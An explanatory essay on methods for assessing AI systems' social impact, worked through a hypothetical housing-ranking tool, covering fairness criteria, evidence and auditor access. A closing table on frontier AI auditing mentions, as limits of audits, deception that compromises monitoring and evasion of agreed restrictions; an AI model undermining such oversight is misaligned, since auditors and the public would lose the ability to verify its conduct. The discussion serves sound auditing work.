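The method's main strength is that it requires auditors to question claimed benefits. They ask for the project's "theory of change", an account of how its work is supposed to produce the intended result, and one criterion is whether there is convincing evidence that the result has occurred. The maker of the housing tool might say that it gets families housed sooner. An auditor would ask for waiting times and might find that the average has not changed, because faster ranking does not increase the number of flats. UNESCO includes a question about effectiveness for systems already in use, but Züger and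 colleagues examine the claim in far more detail. They also ask about matters that a team focused on applicants could easily overlook, such as the working conditions of people who prepare data and what happens to the project when its funding ends.

The core interviews, however, are only with people who work for the project, and auditors interview users or affected people only where they consider it necessary and relevant. The rating questions also rely on words such as "sufficiently" and "convincing". Züger and colleagues plan to describe best and worst cases for each criterion so that different auditors rate alike. They had completed two audits when they wrote the paper and intended to do 15 in their research project. The discrimination criterion is whether the project assessed the potential for discrimination and took steps against it. A conscientious maker could presumably earn a good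 colour on this criterion even if its product still served one group much worse than another.

A housing office with a small budget could combine all three approaches. Before buying a system, it could use UNESCO's questions, which cost little and cover the widest range of issues. A Z-Inspection-style workshop with caseworkers and applicants would show how people actually use a ranking. After a year, the office could ask, as Züger and colleagues do, whether the promised benefits have materialized.

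### Severity, reach, reversibility and likelihood

Any of these methods can produce a long list of possible effects, and assessors need some way to decide which ones deserve the most attention. UNESCO has adapted its scheme from human rights impact assessments. It treats the severity of a harm as a combination of gravity, reach and reversibility, and rates likelihood separately. (UNESCO's own words for the three parts of severity are scale, scope and remediability.)

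| Question | UNESCO's answers | A wrongly low rank in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| How grave is the harm? | Moderate or minor, serious, critical, catastrophic | Serious if it harms a family's health for a time, critical if the damage is significant and lasting |
| How far does it reach? | A description of those affected, and a timescale from short-term to intergenerational | The applicant and everyone in the household, for months or years |
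| Can anyone put it right? | High, medium, low or very low remediability | High if a caseworker corrects the rank within days, low once someone's health has worsened |
| How likely is it? | Low, medium, high, very high | Depends on the applicant's group |

UNESCO gives no formula for combining the answers and encourages teams to justify each one at length. That seems right. If assessors multiplied gravity by the number of people, a clumsy form that wastes ten minutes for each of 4,000 applicants could outscore an error that leaves one family homeless in winter.

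Reversibility depends on whether anyone notices the harm. An office can correct a wrong rank in a minute, but applicants who never see their rank have no reason to complain. Those who speak another language at home may also find it harder to write an appeal. The same error can be less reversible for them than for other applicants, so assessors should rate the two groups separately. UNESCO also asks teams to record where an impact affects some groups more severely than others.

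Likelihood ratings can mislead when a product handles thousands of cases. If the tool ranks 9 out of 100 people in some group too low, each person in the group could consider the error improbable, which is rated "low" on UNESCO's scale, but it is practically certain to happen to somebody. Assessors should therefore state whether they mean the risk to one person or the chance that the harm occurs at all, and give a number if they have one.

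UNESCO rates benefits for significance, reach and likelihood but not for reversibility. It partly makes up for this by reserving its two highest levels of significance for lasting improvements. But a benefit can still disappear. For example, if the tool saves caseworkers time and the council then cuts their posts, applicants lose the extra attention that the maker promised them.

### What would have happened without the product

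An effect counts as an impact of the product only if it would not have happened without the product. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, give an example from environmental assessment, where experts compare the expected level of a pollutant in water with the level expected without the project. For software that replaces or assists an existing procedure, the natural baseline is the procedure's past performance.

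Before the housing office bought the tool, caseworkers working alone ranked 6% of applicants too low, and the rate was the same in both language groups. With the tool, the rate falls to 4% in the larger group and rises to 9% in the smaller one:

| Applicants wrongly ranked too low in a year | Main language at home (3,200) | Another language at home (800) | All (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 192 (6%) | 48 (6%) | 240 (6%) |
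| With the tool | 128 (4%) | 72 (9%) | 200 (5%) |
| Change | 64 fewer | 24 more | 40 fewer |

The top row shows that the office made more errors before it had the tool, so a critic who left that row out could blame the tool for 200 errors a year. The maker could advertise the overall reduction of one-sixth and leave out the middle columns, which show that errors in the smaller group rose by half.

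An assessor should report both how the tool compares with past practice and how the two groups compare with each other, because a product can pass one test and fail the other. If caseworkers alone had wrongly ranked 12% of the smaller group, a rate of 9% would be an improvement for those applicants, even though it is still more than twice the rate in the larger group.

Last year's record is a fair baseline only if little else has changed. If half the caseworkers have left since then, the office would probably make more errors without the tool now than it did then. The office could also compare the tool with other ways of improving its work. For the same price, it could perhaps have hired another caseworker or translated the form, and fixing a neglected procedure in these ways might have helped at least as much. Makers have an incentive to choose the comparison that most favors their product,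 so the office should choose the comparison itself.

### Whether benefits can offset harms

The housing tool spares 64 people in one group an error but adds 24 errors in another. The Z-Inspection catalogue lists this kind of conflict as a tension between accuracy and fairness, but Vetter and colleagues say that their process takes no stance on rival theories of justice. UNESCO rules out violations of human rights and otherwise asks for proportionality, but it lists good and bad impacts in separate tables and leaves officials to weigh them. Züger and colleagues rate each criterion separately. IEEE's certification programme produces a profile of risks and rewards, which someone still has to interpret. The housing tool's assessors therefore have to decide for themselves how to weigh the errors, and they have at least three options.

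**Adding up all effects** means counting every wrongly ranked applicant equally, so 200 errors are better than 240 and the office should keep the tool. Giving it up would mean 64 more errors among applicants in the larger group, who also need homes. But keeping it benefits some applicants at the expense of others, who are not compensated. The sum also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If errors are harder to reverse for people in the smaller group, each should count for more, and the result changes once one of them counts more than about 2.7 times as much as an error in the larger group (64 divided by 24). An assessor who adds up effects should publish the weights.

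**A rule against making any group worse off** would require the office to reject the tool, because the error rate in the smaller group rises from 6% to 9%. The rule blocks changes that help a majority but harm a minority, and it is easy to check. However, its results depend on how assessors divide people into groups. If they divide applicants finely enough, almost any change will hurt some group, and in a group of 50 a single error moves the rate by two percentage points. The rule also protects unfair advantages. Suppose an office's caseworkers wrongly rank 3% of the larger group and 12% of the smaller one, and a tool would bring both rates to 4%. Total errors would fall from 192 to 160 and the gap would close, but the rule would forbid the tool because the larger group's error rate would rise by one percentage point.

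**Giving priority to the worst off** permits the tool in the imagined office, because the tool helps the people the old procedure served worst. In the actual case, this view counts against the tool if the worst off are the group with the higher error rate. But the worst off could also be the households with the most urgent need, whatever language they speak at home. If most of the 64 people spared an error were living in shelters, and most of the 24 additional people subject to one were in slightly overcrowded flats, this view would favour the tool. The totals do not show how these people were housed, so assessors would have to look at the files.

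For a tool that ranks people by urgency, giving priority to the worst off seems the most fitting of the three principles. A housing office ranks applicants because it believes the neediest should come first, so it would be strange to judge the ranking by a different principle. The rule against making any group worse off is still useful as a warning. When a group loses, someone should have to explain in writing why that is acceptable, and discrimination law may require this anyway.

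Equal rates are not necessarily the right goal, because equalising them can do harm. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes simulations of bank lending in which the lender had to approve loans at the same rate in two groups. In a substantial number of runs, the disadvantaged group received so many unaffordable loans that defaults harmed it more than the extra credit helped. In the housing case, the office could equalise the rates by letting the larger group's error rate rise to 9%, but this would produce 360 errors a year and help nobody.

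The office may have options besides using the tool for everyone and giving it up. It could use the tool only for applicants who speak the main language at home and leave the other 800 to caseworkers. The old and new error rates suggest that this would produce 128 plus 48 errors, or 176, which is fewer than under either procedure alone, and no group would do worse than before. Someone would have to merge the two lists fairly, and treating applicants differently by language needs a legal justification. A translated form might work better. An assessor who has found an option that all three views accept should not spend long arguing over which view is correct.

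Offsetting harms against benefits is much less troubling when the same person bears the harm, enjoys the benefit and has a choice. Someone who uses a translation app may accept a few mistakes in return for speed. Applicants for social housing have not agreed to such a trade-off, and most do not know that a tool is ranking them. Averaging scores into a single grade can hide the same kind of offsetting.

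### The objection that assessors construct the impacts

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an impact is something the people involved have agreed to measure as a stand-in for harm. This challenges the assumption made so far, that impacts already exist for assessors to find. Environmental assessors, for example, record changes in water and soil, but do not measure the harms themselves, such as illness, ruined crops and a river where nobody can swim any more. Metcalf and colleagues call impact assessment "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor" because it also requires guessing what the world would be like without the project.

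The impacts an assessment reports can differ greatly from the harms people suffer. In 2018 Facebook had a consultancy assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants reported impacts on rights such as security and privacy, including the possibility that Facebook would fail to remove accounts that incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants did not mention the refugee crisis.

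Another of their examples is child-protection software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which predicted whether someone would report a child to the authorities again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks pointed out that these are official procedures, not harm to a child. A family that the authorities watch closely will score higher on both, whether or not anyone mistreats the child.

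Metcalf and colleagues call the underlying problem the "assessor's regress". People assess a system to find out what harm it does, but they can't tell whether the assessment was good enough without knowing what harm the system does, which itself requires an assessment. Assessors tend to consider only the harms their tools can measure, and the people who suffer most usually have the least say in what gets measured. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* likewise describes the definition of an impact as an ethical choice that puts some concerns or communities ahead of others.

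The housing figures are open to this objection. "Wrongly ranked too low" presupposes a correct rank, which somebody had to decide. If experienced caseworkers decided it by rereading the files, they would have missed whatever applicants left out of the form, and the true rate in the smaller group could be well above 9%. People who gave up on the form and never applied don't appear in any of the columns. The count also doesn't measure how a wrong rank affects a family, which might spend another winter with mould in a child's bedroom.

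Metcalf and colleagues still see a point in assessment. They write that "constructed" is not the opposite of "real". Since people have to construct impacts one way or another, they argue, people should construct them as close to the harms as possible, with several kinds of experts and the affected communities. On their account, the regress ends when a body with legitimate authority to demand changes accepts that the assessors have covered enough.

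Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer what is probably the best reply, because they explain how to do the constructing well. Social scientists have measured abstract and disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years by separating two questions that AI researchers often run together: what the concept should mean here, and whether a particular instrument measures that meaning. Tenants can debate the first question without knowing any statistics. In the housing case, they might insist that "too low" means lower than a household with less urgent need, as established by a visit and an interpreter rather than by the form. Researchers can then test whether their instrument captures that meaning, for instance by checking whether the result looks reasonable to the people it concerns, whether it agrees with other evidence such as successful appeals, and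 what happens once people start to act on the number.

This reply weakens the objection considerably. The regress would be decisive if an assessment could be tested only by another assessment of the same kind, but appeals, home visits and complaints provide evidence that does not depend on the assessors' original definitions. The reply still does not tell anyone which meaning to choose. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp raise this problem against Z-Inspection, asking what its experts should base their choices on when they turn general values into specific measures. They propose asking what a concept is for in the given setting, choosing the interpretation that serves that purpose, and only then picking a measure. The purpose is fairly clear for a housing list, but in other settings people will disagree about the purpose too, and somebody will have to decide it.

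Practice lags behind these proposals. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) finds that affected communities still have few ways to shape what AI evaluations measure. It also cites a review in which 21.7% of AI benchmarks lacked a definition of what they were meant to measure. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), most ethical measures also focus too narrowly on isolated components.

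Even a well-designed measure may not help applicants if only the maker and the office can act on it. Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that technology firms will inevitably have some discretion over the assessment, because it relies on knowledge only they have. He adds that the resulting documents can later be used to hold firms to account. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues suggest giving the public the right to see those documents and contest them in court, even where judges do not currently recognise the harm itself. A tenants' association could then challenge the office's definition of "too low" before a judge.

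## Choosing criteria and making them checkable

The assessors of the housing tool have listed harms and benefits, but before they can check whether the tool is fair, they have to decide what would count as fair and which facts would settle the question. Otherwise the maker could call the ranking fair and the tenants' association could call it unfair without either contradicting the evidence.

### The VCIO model

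In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed the VCIO model for choosing criteria and making them checkable. It is named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, with full tables of questions and answers. VDE is a German association for electrical engineering, and experts from several universities and from companies such as Bosch and Siemens also took part.

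A value is a general ethical concern. The specification covers five: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. A criterion is a condition that defines what it means to fulfil or violate a value. For transparency, one criterion is that the maker documents its data sets. Assessors usually can't observe directly whether a product meets a criterion, so they use indicators, which are signs put as questions. One indicator for this criterion is whether the maker has documented where its data came from. The observable is the fact that decides the answer, on a scale from A (best) to G (worst):

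| Level | What assessors find about the origin of the data |
|---|---|
| A | Structured datasheets with details of how the maker handled the data, who collected them and by what method |
| B | Structured datasheets on the same points, with some information missing |
| C | Information on the same points, with gaps and without structured datasheets |
| D | Only general information |
| E, F | Not used for this indicator |
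| G | No documentation |

Other indicators use more or fewer levels. The renewable energy indicator uses all seven, from less than 20% of the supply for the servers used in development (G) to at least 99% in data centres that are also climate positive (A). The data protection law indicator uses only two, because an organisation either complies with the General Data Protection Regulation or does not.

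Suppose the maker of the housing tool can say only that it trained the model on old applications from three towns. That earns a D, and the assessors can't find out whether applicants who spoke another language had an interpreter when they filled in the forms. Datasheets at level A would describe how the towns collected the applications, but they would not show that the data are good. A separate indicator under reliability covers data quality.

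VDE SPEC 90012 describes products regardless of the risk they pose and sets no minimum levels. A housing office can therefore set its own, such as at least a B for the origin of the data. This minimum is separate from how the letters combine into a grade for each value.

### Why every level needs its own ethical decision

The AI Ethics Impact Group holds that people can care about transparency without accepting the questions listed under it. In a passage that Hauschke and Hildebrandt reprint, the group writes that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and that "the normative load runs through all four levels". People therefore make ethical choices even when they write the answer options.

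The transparency indicator measures who can see which kinds of data a system uses as input, and its levels run from everyone at the top to nobody outside the development team. This order seems right for the housing tool, because applicants who know that the number of people per bedroom counts will remember to state it. But a few might exaggerate the number, and the maker of fraud-detection software would have a stronger reason for secrecy. Someone who gave that reason more weight could accept the value, the criterion and the indicator and still rank access for regulators, researchers and courts above access for everyone.

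The letters are therefore less objective than they look, but the model lists each choice separately, so critics can identify the ones they reject. This is also a reason to involve affected people in writing the observables. Consulting them only on the values would achieve little, since hardly anyone objects to fairness or privacy in general.

### A fifth level: principles

In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) add principles between values and criteria and call the result the VPCIO model. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action. Their three values are well-being, justice and understanding. They treat transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, which are values in VDE SPEC 90012, as principles that serve those three values.

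One of their chains goes from the value of well-being to the principle of enhancing people's autonomy, and then to the criterion that the system enhances human decision-making. An indicator for this criterion is whether the system encourages users to make decisions. Their main case, a robot that scouts for radiological hazards, earns an A on this indicator if it gives the operator all relevant information and the operator can choose another option as easily as the one it suggests. By the same standard, a caseworker in the housing case should be able to move a family up the list as easily as leave it where the tool put it.

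Martin and colleagues add a level of principles below values, arguing that values alone are too vague to guide developers and that most ethics guidelines consist of principles anyway. That is true, but the new level adds another step that nobody can deduce from the level above. It also changes less than it seems to, because their criteria for accountability come entirely from VDE SPEC 90012, so assessors would check much the same facts under a different heading.

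Their comparison of two imagined failures is more useful. In the first, the robot detects people of colour only 50% of the time and other people 95% of the time. In the second, an app that swaps faces in photos gives worse results when one person is white and the other is not. Both products fail on non-discrimination, but the robot's failure could lead to deaths. Martin and colleagues consider it reasonable to say that the robot does not fulfil the value of justice at all, while the app, which people use for private entertainment, might just get a lower grade that its users can see. They conclude that minimum levels depend on the use and that no single version of the model suits every AI system.

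### MISSION KI: letting the need for protection decide

If minimum levels depend on the use, someone has to set them for each product. The MISSION KI standard of November 2025 contains a procedure for doing so. It is a voluntary German standard for AI that falls below the high-risk threshold of the EU AI Act, and it mainly addresses start-ups and other small companies. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), VDE developed it with PwC Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and two organisations that specialise in testing AI. The method builds on the VCIO model, and the OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tools, lists six quality dimensions with their criteria:

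| Quality dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to attacks on AI systems |
| Data quality, protection and management | Data quality and integrity; protection of personal data; protection of proprietary data; access to data |
| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unjustified distortions; accessibility; participation of stakeholders |
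| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability; external communication |
| Human supervision and control | People's capacity to act; human supervision |

A company first describes what its system is for and how it works. It then carries out a protection needs analysis, which rates how much each requirement matters for this use, typically as high, moderate or low. It can leave out some criteria or whole dimensions under defined conditions, but never reliability. The company then rates its system from A to D on observables. The system passes if every criterion reaches the minimum for its protection need, and a high need requires an A. A pass means the company's documented measures appear appropriate, but does not include an estimate of the remaining risk.

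The OECD entry illustrates the analysis with software that optimises electricity distribution. According to the entry, non-discrimination matters little for this software because it decides on technical grounds, while transparency matters a great deal because operators and regulators must be able to check its decisions. But non-discrimination would matter if the software also decided which districts lose power first in a shortage, because it could choose the same poor districts every time on purely technical grounds.

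A company could easily miss this because the analysis in VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) covers the damage that could arise if a system does not function as intended. Software that always cuts off the same districts might be functioning as intended. Companies also have an incentive to find low needs, which make the test easier, and outside validation is optional.

The housing tool probably counts as high-risk in the EU, so the standard is not meant for it. An office could still use the procedure. It would presumably find a high need for non-discrimination and human supervision, and a low need to protect proprietary data. If the office publishes these ratings with its tender, suppliers can see in advance where they need an A.

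### Criteria for environmental and economic effects

None of MISSION KI's six dimensions covers energy use, emissions or competition between suppliers. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the AI Act mentions environmental well-being but contains no detailed criteria for it, and that researchers have not studied the subject much. VDE SPEC 90012 includes three ecological indicators under fairness, covering renewable energy, energy reports and electronic waste.

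Rohde, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI*, go much further, with 19 criteria and 67 indicators:

| Dimension | Number of criteria | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of the organisation | 6 | A code of conduct; a way to report errors and unfair decisions |
| Social | 6 | Assessment of the potential for discrimination; diversity of the team |
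| Ecological | 4 | Carbon footprint; share of hardware that someone reuses |
| Economic | 3 | Access to code and data; compatibility with other systems; fair wages along the whole life cycle |

They drew on 112 academic publications and eight existing assessment methods, including Canada's questionnaire. The literature offered few economic indicators, so they devised their own. They then tried out a questionnaire with four organisations that develop AI. They had agreed not to publish the data, so outsiders cannot see how well the indicators worked. An earlier publication from the same project, *Nachhaltigkeitskriterien für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) by the Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW) in Berlin, had only thirteen criteria, which shows that the length of such a list is a choice.

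*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) distinguishes between using AI to promote sustainability and developing AI in an environmentally responsible way. A product can do well on one and badly on the other. Rohde and colleagues point out that AI can analyse satellite images to estimate farm yields or to speed up the search for oil and gas. Running the search on efficient servers does not reduce the pollution from the oil. Most of their ecological criteria concern the system's own footprint, but one covers what the system is used for.

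Wider lists also produce more conflicts between criteria. Moving computation to a large cloud provider often saves energy, but it can strengthen the few companies that dominate the market. Rohde and colleagues leave such conflicts to public negotiation. Züger and colleagues, who started from their list, adopt a model of sustainability that puts the environment first, society second and the economy last. Under that order, assessors would favour the energy saving in the cloud example, though a small supplier might reasonably dispute this.

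For the housing tool, most ecological criteria would add little, because ranking 4,000 applications a year probably takes very little electricity. An economic criterion could matter more. If the office can't transfer its records to a rival product, it may have to keep a tool it knows is unfair. A sensible approach is to start from a wide list and remove criteria that don't apply, giving a written reason for each removal. Assessors who start from a short list may never think of the criteria it leaves out.

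### Four tests for a good criterion

Long lists of criteria contain some weak ones. A good criterion concerns a real impact, gets the same rating from two assessors, distinguishes good products from bad ones and is hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. Since assessors apply a criterion through its indicators and observables, they have to test those too.

Assessors can check whether a criterion bears on a real impact by asking who would be worse off if a product failed it. Rohde and colleagues, for example, include a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside it, among their transparency indicators. The count is easy to look up, and smaller models are often easier to understand. But a wrong rank harms a family just as much when it comes from a small model. An indicator of whether caseworkers can explain a rank to the family would be more closely related to the harm.

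Vague wording makes assessors disagree. In VDE SPEC 90012, a system gets an A for ease of use if its intended users understand it with "no effort" and a B if they need "little effort". If a caseworker hesitates for ten seconds, one assessor might record an A and another a B. The percentages for renewable energy leave much less room for disagreement. An office that doubts its wording can have two people rate the same products separately and compare the results.

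High agreement can mislead, however, if nearly all products get the same rating. Suppose each of two assessors gives an A to 90% of products and a B to the rest. Even if they rated at random, they would agree on 82% of products (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, they have done hardly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

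Here it is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

A criterion that nearly every product meets also does little to separate good products from bad ones. Compliance with data protection law is probably an example, since few suppliers in Europe would admit to breaking it. Such a criterion can still serve as a useful minimum requirement, but a buyer choosing between five lawful products needs other criteria.

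The most serious problem is that a maker can satisfy a criterion on paper without improving its product. Under the VDE SPEC 90012 indicator on fairness metrics, a maker gets an A if it has several metrics that match its definition of fairness throughout the product's life, has developed them with the people concerned, and documents them publicly. The levels do not depend on what the metrics show, so a maker could measure its product's unfairness well, publish the figures, change nothing and keep its A. To prevent this, at least one observable for each important criterion should be a result.

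These tests can conflict. Two assessors will easily agree on whether a document exists, but a document is also the easiest thing for a maker to produce. Züger and colleagues describe the indicators of Rohde and colleagues as allowing relatively simple yes-or-no answers. They went beyond such indicators and rely mostly on open interviews, from which they can learn much more, but two auditors may judge the same interview differently. Measured results do well on both counts, though they take more resources to obtain.

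### One criterion for the housing tool

Suppose again that caseworkers read only the top 1,000 files, and that a wrongly low rank means that an urgent household ends up below them. In the larger language group, 800 households have an urgent need, and in the smaller group 240 do. The tool's error figures then mean that it misses 128 urgent households in the larger group (16%) and 72 in the smaller one (30%). A criterion that covers this harm could look as follows:

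| Level | Housing tool |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness |
| Criterion | Urgent households have the same chance of reaching a caseworker, whatever language they speak at home |
| Indicator | How far apart are the two groups in the share of urgent households that the tool misses? |
| Observable | The gap in percentage points, based on home visits with an interpreter to a random sample of applicants |

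The office could award an A for a gap of up to 5 points, a C for up to 10, an E for more than 10, and a G if nobody has measured it. The tool has a gap of 14 points, so it would get an E. An A or a C should also require that neither group does worse than before the office had the tool, so that the maker can't earn either grade by making results worse for the larger group.

Each step involved a choice that the value of fairness did not settle. The criterion concerns the chance of reaching a caseworker, but it could have concerned the chance of getting a flat. The indicator uses the difference between two rates, but it could have used their ratio. If the tool missed 1% of one group and 3% of the other, the difference would be only 2 points, but the second rate would be three times the first. For the observable, a gap of 5 points means that the tool misses about 12 more urgent households a year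 in the smaller group than it would at the larger group's rate, and the tenants' association might well think that is too many for an A.

The criterion's weakness is the number of visits it requires. The office would need about 440 random visits to find 60 urgent households in each group. Even then, the 14-point gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the office could not rule out a true gap of zero. Levels finer than the measurement would imply precision it doesn't have. To gather enough visits, several offices with the same tool could pool theirs, or one office could collect them over a few years.

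### How the choice of fairness measure changes the verdict

The maker could object that the office chose the one measure on which its product looks bad. Hauschke and Hildebrandt list several typical fairness metrics, including statistical parity, equality of opportunity and "fairness through unawareness", which means that the system does not use the sensitive characteristic. Equal precision, another common measure, means that a high rank is equally trustworthy in both groups. The same 1,000 files give these results:

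| Measure | Main language at home | Another language at home | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness: the model does not use the applicant's language | Not used | Not used | Fair |
| Statistical parity: share of all applicants in the top 1,000 | 25% (800 of 3,200) | 25% (200 of 800) | Fair |
| Equal precision: share of those in the top 1,000 whose need is urgent | 84% (672 of 800) | 84% (168 of 200) | Fair |
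| Equal false positives: share of non-urgent applicants in the top 1,000 | 5.3% (128 of 2,400) | 5.7% (32 of 560) | Almost fair |
| Equality of opportunity: share of urgent applicants in the top 1,000 | 84% (672 of 800) | 70% (168 of 240) | Unfair |

All five rows are correct. The conflict comes from a difference between the groups, since 25% of the larger group but 30% of the smaller one are in urgent need. In each group, two products have to be equal:

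share in the top 1,000 × precision = share in urgent need × share of urgent applicants found

Both sides give the proportion of the group that is urgent and in the top 1,000. For the larger group, this is 25% × 84%, or 21%. For the smaller group, it is 25% × 84% = 30% × 70%, also 21%. If two groups have the same share in the top 1,000 and the same precision, but different levels of need, the share of urgent applicants found must differ.

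Better software can't remove this conflict. If there were enough places at the top, a tool that made no mistakes would put 25% of one group and 30% of the other there, so it would fail on statistical parity. Someone has to decide which measure matters most for the product's purpose.

For a housing list, equality of opportunity fairly clearly matters most, because the office ranks applicants to find urgent households. Statistical parity takes no account of need. Unawareness is even worse, because the harm comes from facts missing from the form, and the model can reproduce it without any data on applicants' language. For a tool that flags people for benefit fraud, false positives would matter more, since a false accusation harms the person accused.

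After choosing a measure, the office still has to decide what to do about a bad result. It could reserve more of the top 1,000 places for the smaller group. If precision stayed at 84%, equality of opportunity would require giving that group about 231 places instead of 200, and about 26 urgent households in the larger group would lose their places to 26 in the smaller one. A better form might instead give urgent households some of the 160 places that now go to households without an urgent need, without displacing other urgent households.

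### Fixed or tailored criteria

Criteria that fit one product closely often don't apply to others. The housing criterion, for example, would be useless for a face-swapping app. Criteria that apply to every product tend to be about documents and procedures.

Fixed criteria let buyers compare products, which is why VDE recommends MISSION KI to public buyers. They also leave makers less room to choose the questions they can answer well. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024) warn that developers may put their own interests first where adequate norms are missing, but they also think no single assessment can suit every context. They propose standardising the process, including who takes part, what triggers an assessment and who oversees it, so that assessors can adapt the content within limits.

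Züger and colleagues tailor less, keeping the 32 criteria and most of the questions the same and adapting a small number of questions, for example on harms and technical details. They learned from their first two audits that even projects with similar aims, such as supporting democratic processes, need some questions of their own. They argue that the results remain comparable. This is only partly convincing, because questions about harm are among the most important. If one project's questions about harm were much more searching than another's, the same colour could mean different things.

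Comparison matters most between products that compete for the same job. A housing office never has to choose between a housing tool and a robot that collects litter. Housing offices could therefore agree on one set of criteria for housing tools, with the same definitions and levels, and each office could set its own minimums. This would keep most of the benefit of fixed criteria and still allow questions about interpreters and application forms.

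Someone other than the maker should settle any remaining criteria in writing before anyone sees the results. A maker that chose its measure after seeing the results could truthfully advertise that the housing tool had passed three fairness tests.

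## Gathering evidence and recording the reasoning

Once the criteria for the housing tool are written down, the assessors need evidence for a finding on each one. For the fairness criterion, a ten-page fairness policy from the maker would be evidence of what the company intends, but it wouldn't show whether a household in urgent need that filled in the form in a second language will ever reach a caseworker.

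### What each kind of evidence can show

For claims about how a product affects people, evidence is stronger the closer it comes to the actual effect and the less the maker controls it. By that standard, the usual kinds rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show about the housing tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and minutes | The maker has a rule, or its managers discussed the language problem in March | Whether anyone followed the rule |
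| Technical documents | Which data the maker used and how the model turns facts into a score | Whether the documents describe the version in use |
| Interviews | How caseworkers say they use the ranking, and problems that nobody wrote down | Whether people remember correctly and speak freely |
| Tests by the maker | How the tool performs on cases the maker chose | Which other tests the maker ran and kept to itself |
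| Tests by the assessor | How the tool performs on cases the assessor chose | Whether real applications resemble the test cases |
| Records from real use | Which ranks real applicants got and what happened to them next | Anything nobody recorded, such as people who gave up on the form |

The ranking of evidence depends on the claim. If the question is whether managers knew about the language problem before launch, meeting minutes are better evidence than any test. Interviews, which Züger and colleagues mostly rely on, are often the quickest way to learn what to look for in the records.

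*Ethical Assurance* (2021) borrows three tests for evidence from the courts. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim, material if it bears on something in dispute, and admissible if no rule excludes it. For example, nobody disputes that the housing tool ignores applicants' language, so further proof would be immaterial. Assessors can also set their own rules of admissibility. A sensible rule would be to accept the maker's test results only with a complete list of the tests it ran. Otherwise, a maker that ran ten tests could submit only the best two.

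Different kinds of evidence are most useful when they can contradict each other. For example, a caseworker may say in an interview that she reads every file, while the system log shows that nobody opened the files below rank 1,000. Assessors would miss this discrepancy if they relied on either source alone.

### What each level of access allows an assessor to conclude

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, use a typology with four kinds of access. In the housing case, they would work like this:

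- **Black-box access** means that assessors can enter applications and see the scores. They could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether they mention a damp bedroom. They may then conclude that leaving it out costs a family 300 places, say, but not why.
- **Grey-box access** includes some of the model's inner workings, such as how much each fact adds to the score. Assessors may then also say which omissions matter most.
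- **White-box access** covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Assessors can alter the model and see whether a correction would work.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers documents, methods and the maker's internal test results. From these, assessors can learn whether the maker knew about the problem.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, also counts the training data as part of white-box access. In its account, the model's owner typically has white-box access, a company using someone else's model has grey-box access, and a regulator who arrives afterwards has only black-box access. Conclusions from black-box access deserve less confidence because the investigator has to infer from the model's behaviour what the owner could look up.

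Even with full access to the model, the assessors would not learn how many real applicants forget to mention a damp bedroom. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody has a complete view of a complex system. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. For a product as simple as the housing tool, access to applicants is probably more useful than access to the weights.

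Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, have worked out in detail how access limits conclusions. They write about companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Time and access | Example of a permissible conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal information | In three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
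| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, staff interviews, records of decisions | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
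| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In the first example conclusion, the auditors state how long they looked and report only that they found no evidence. Someone writing a press release could easily shorten this to "auditors confirm that the system is safe", but three weeks is too short to establish that. The assurance levels describe the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, not the quality of what was audited, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

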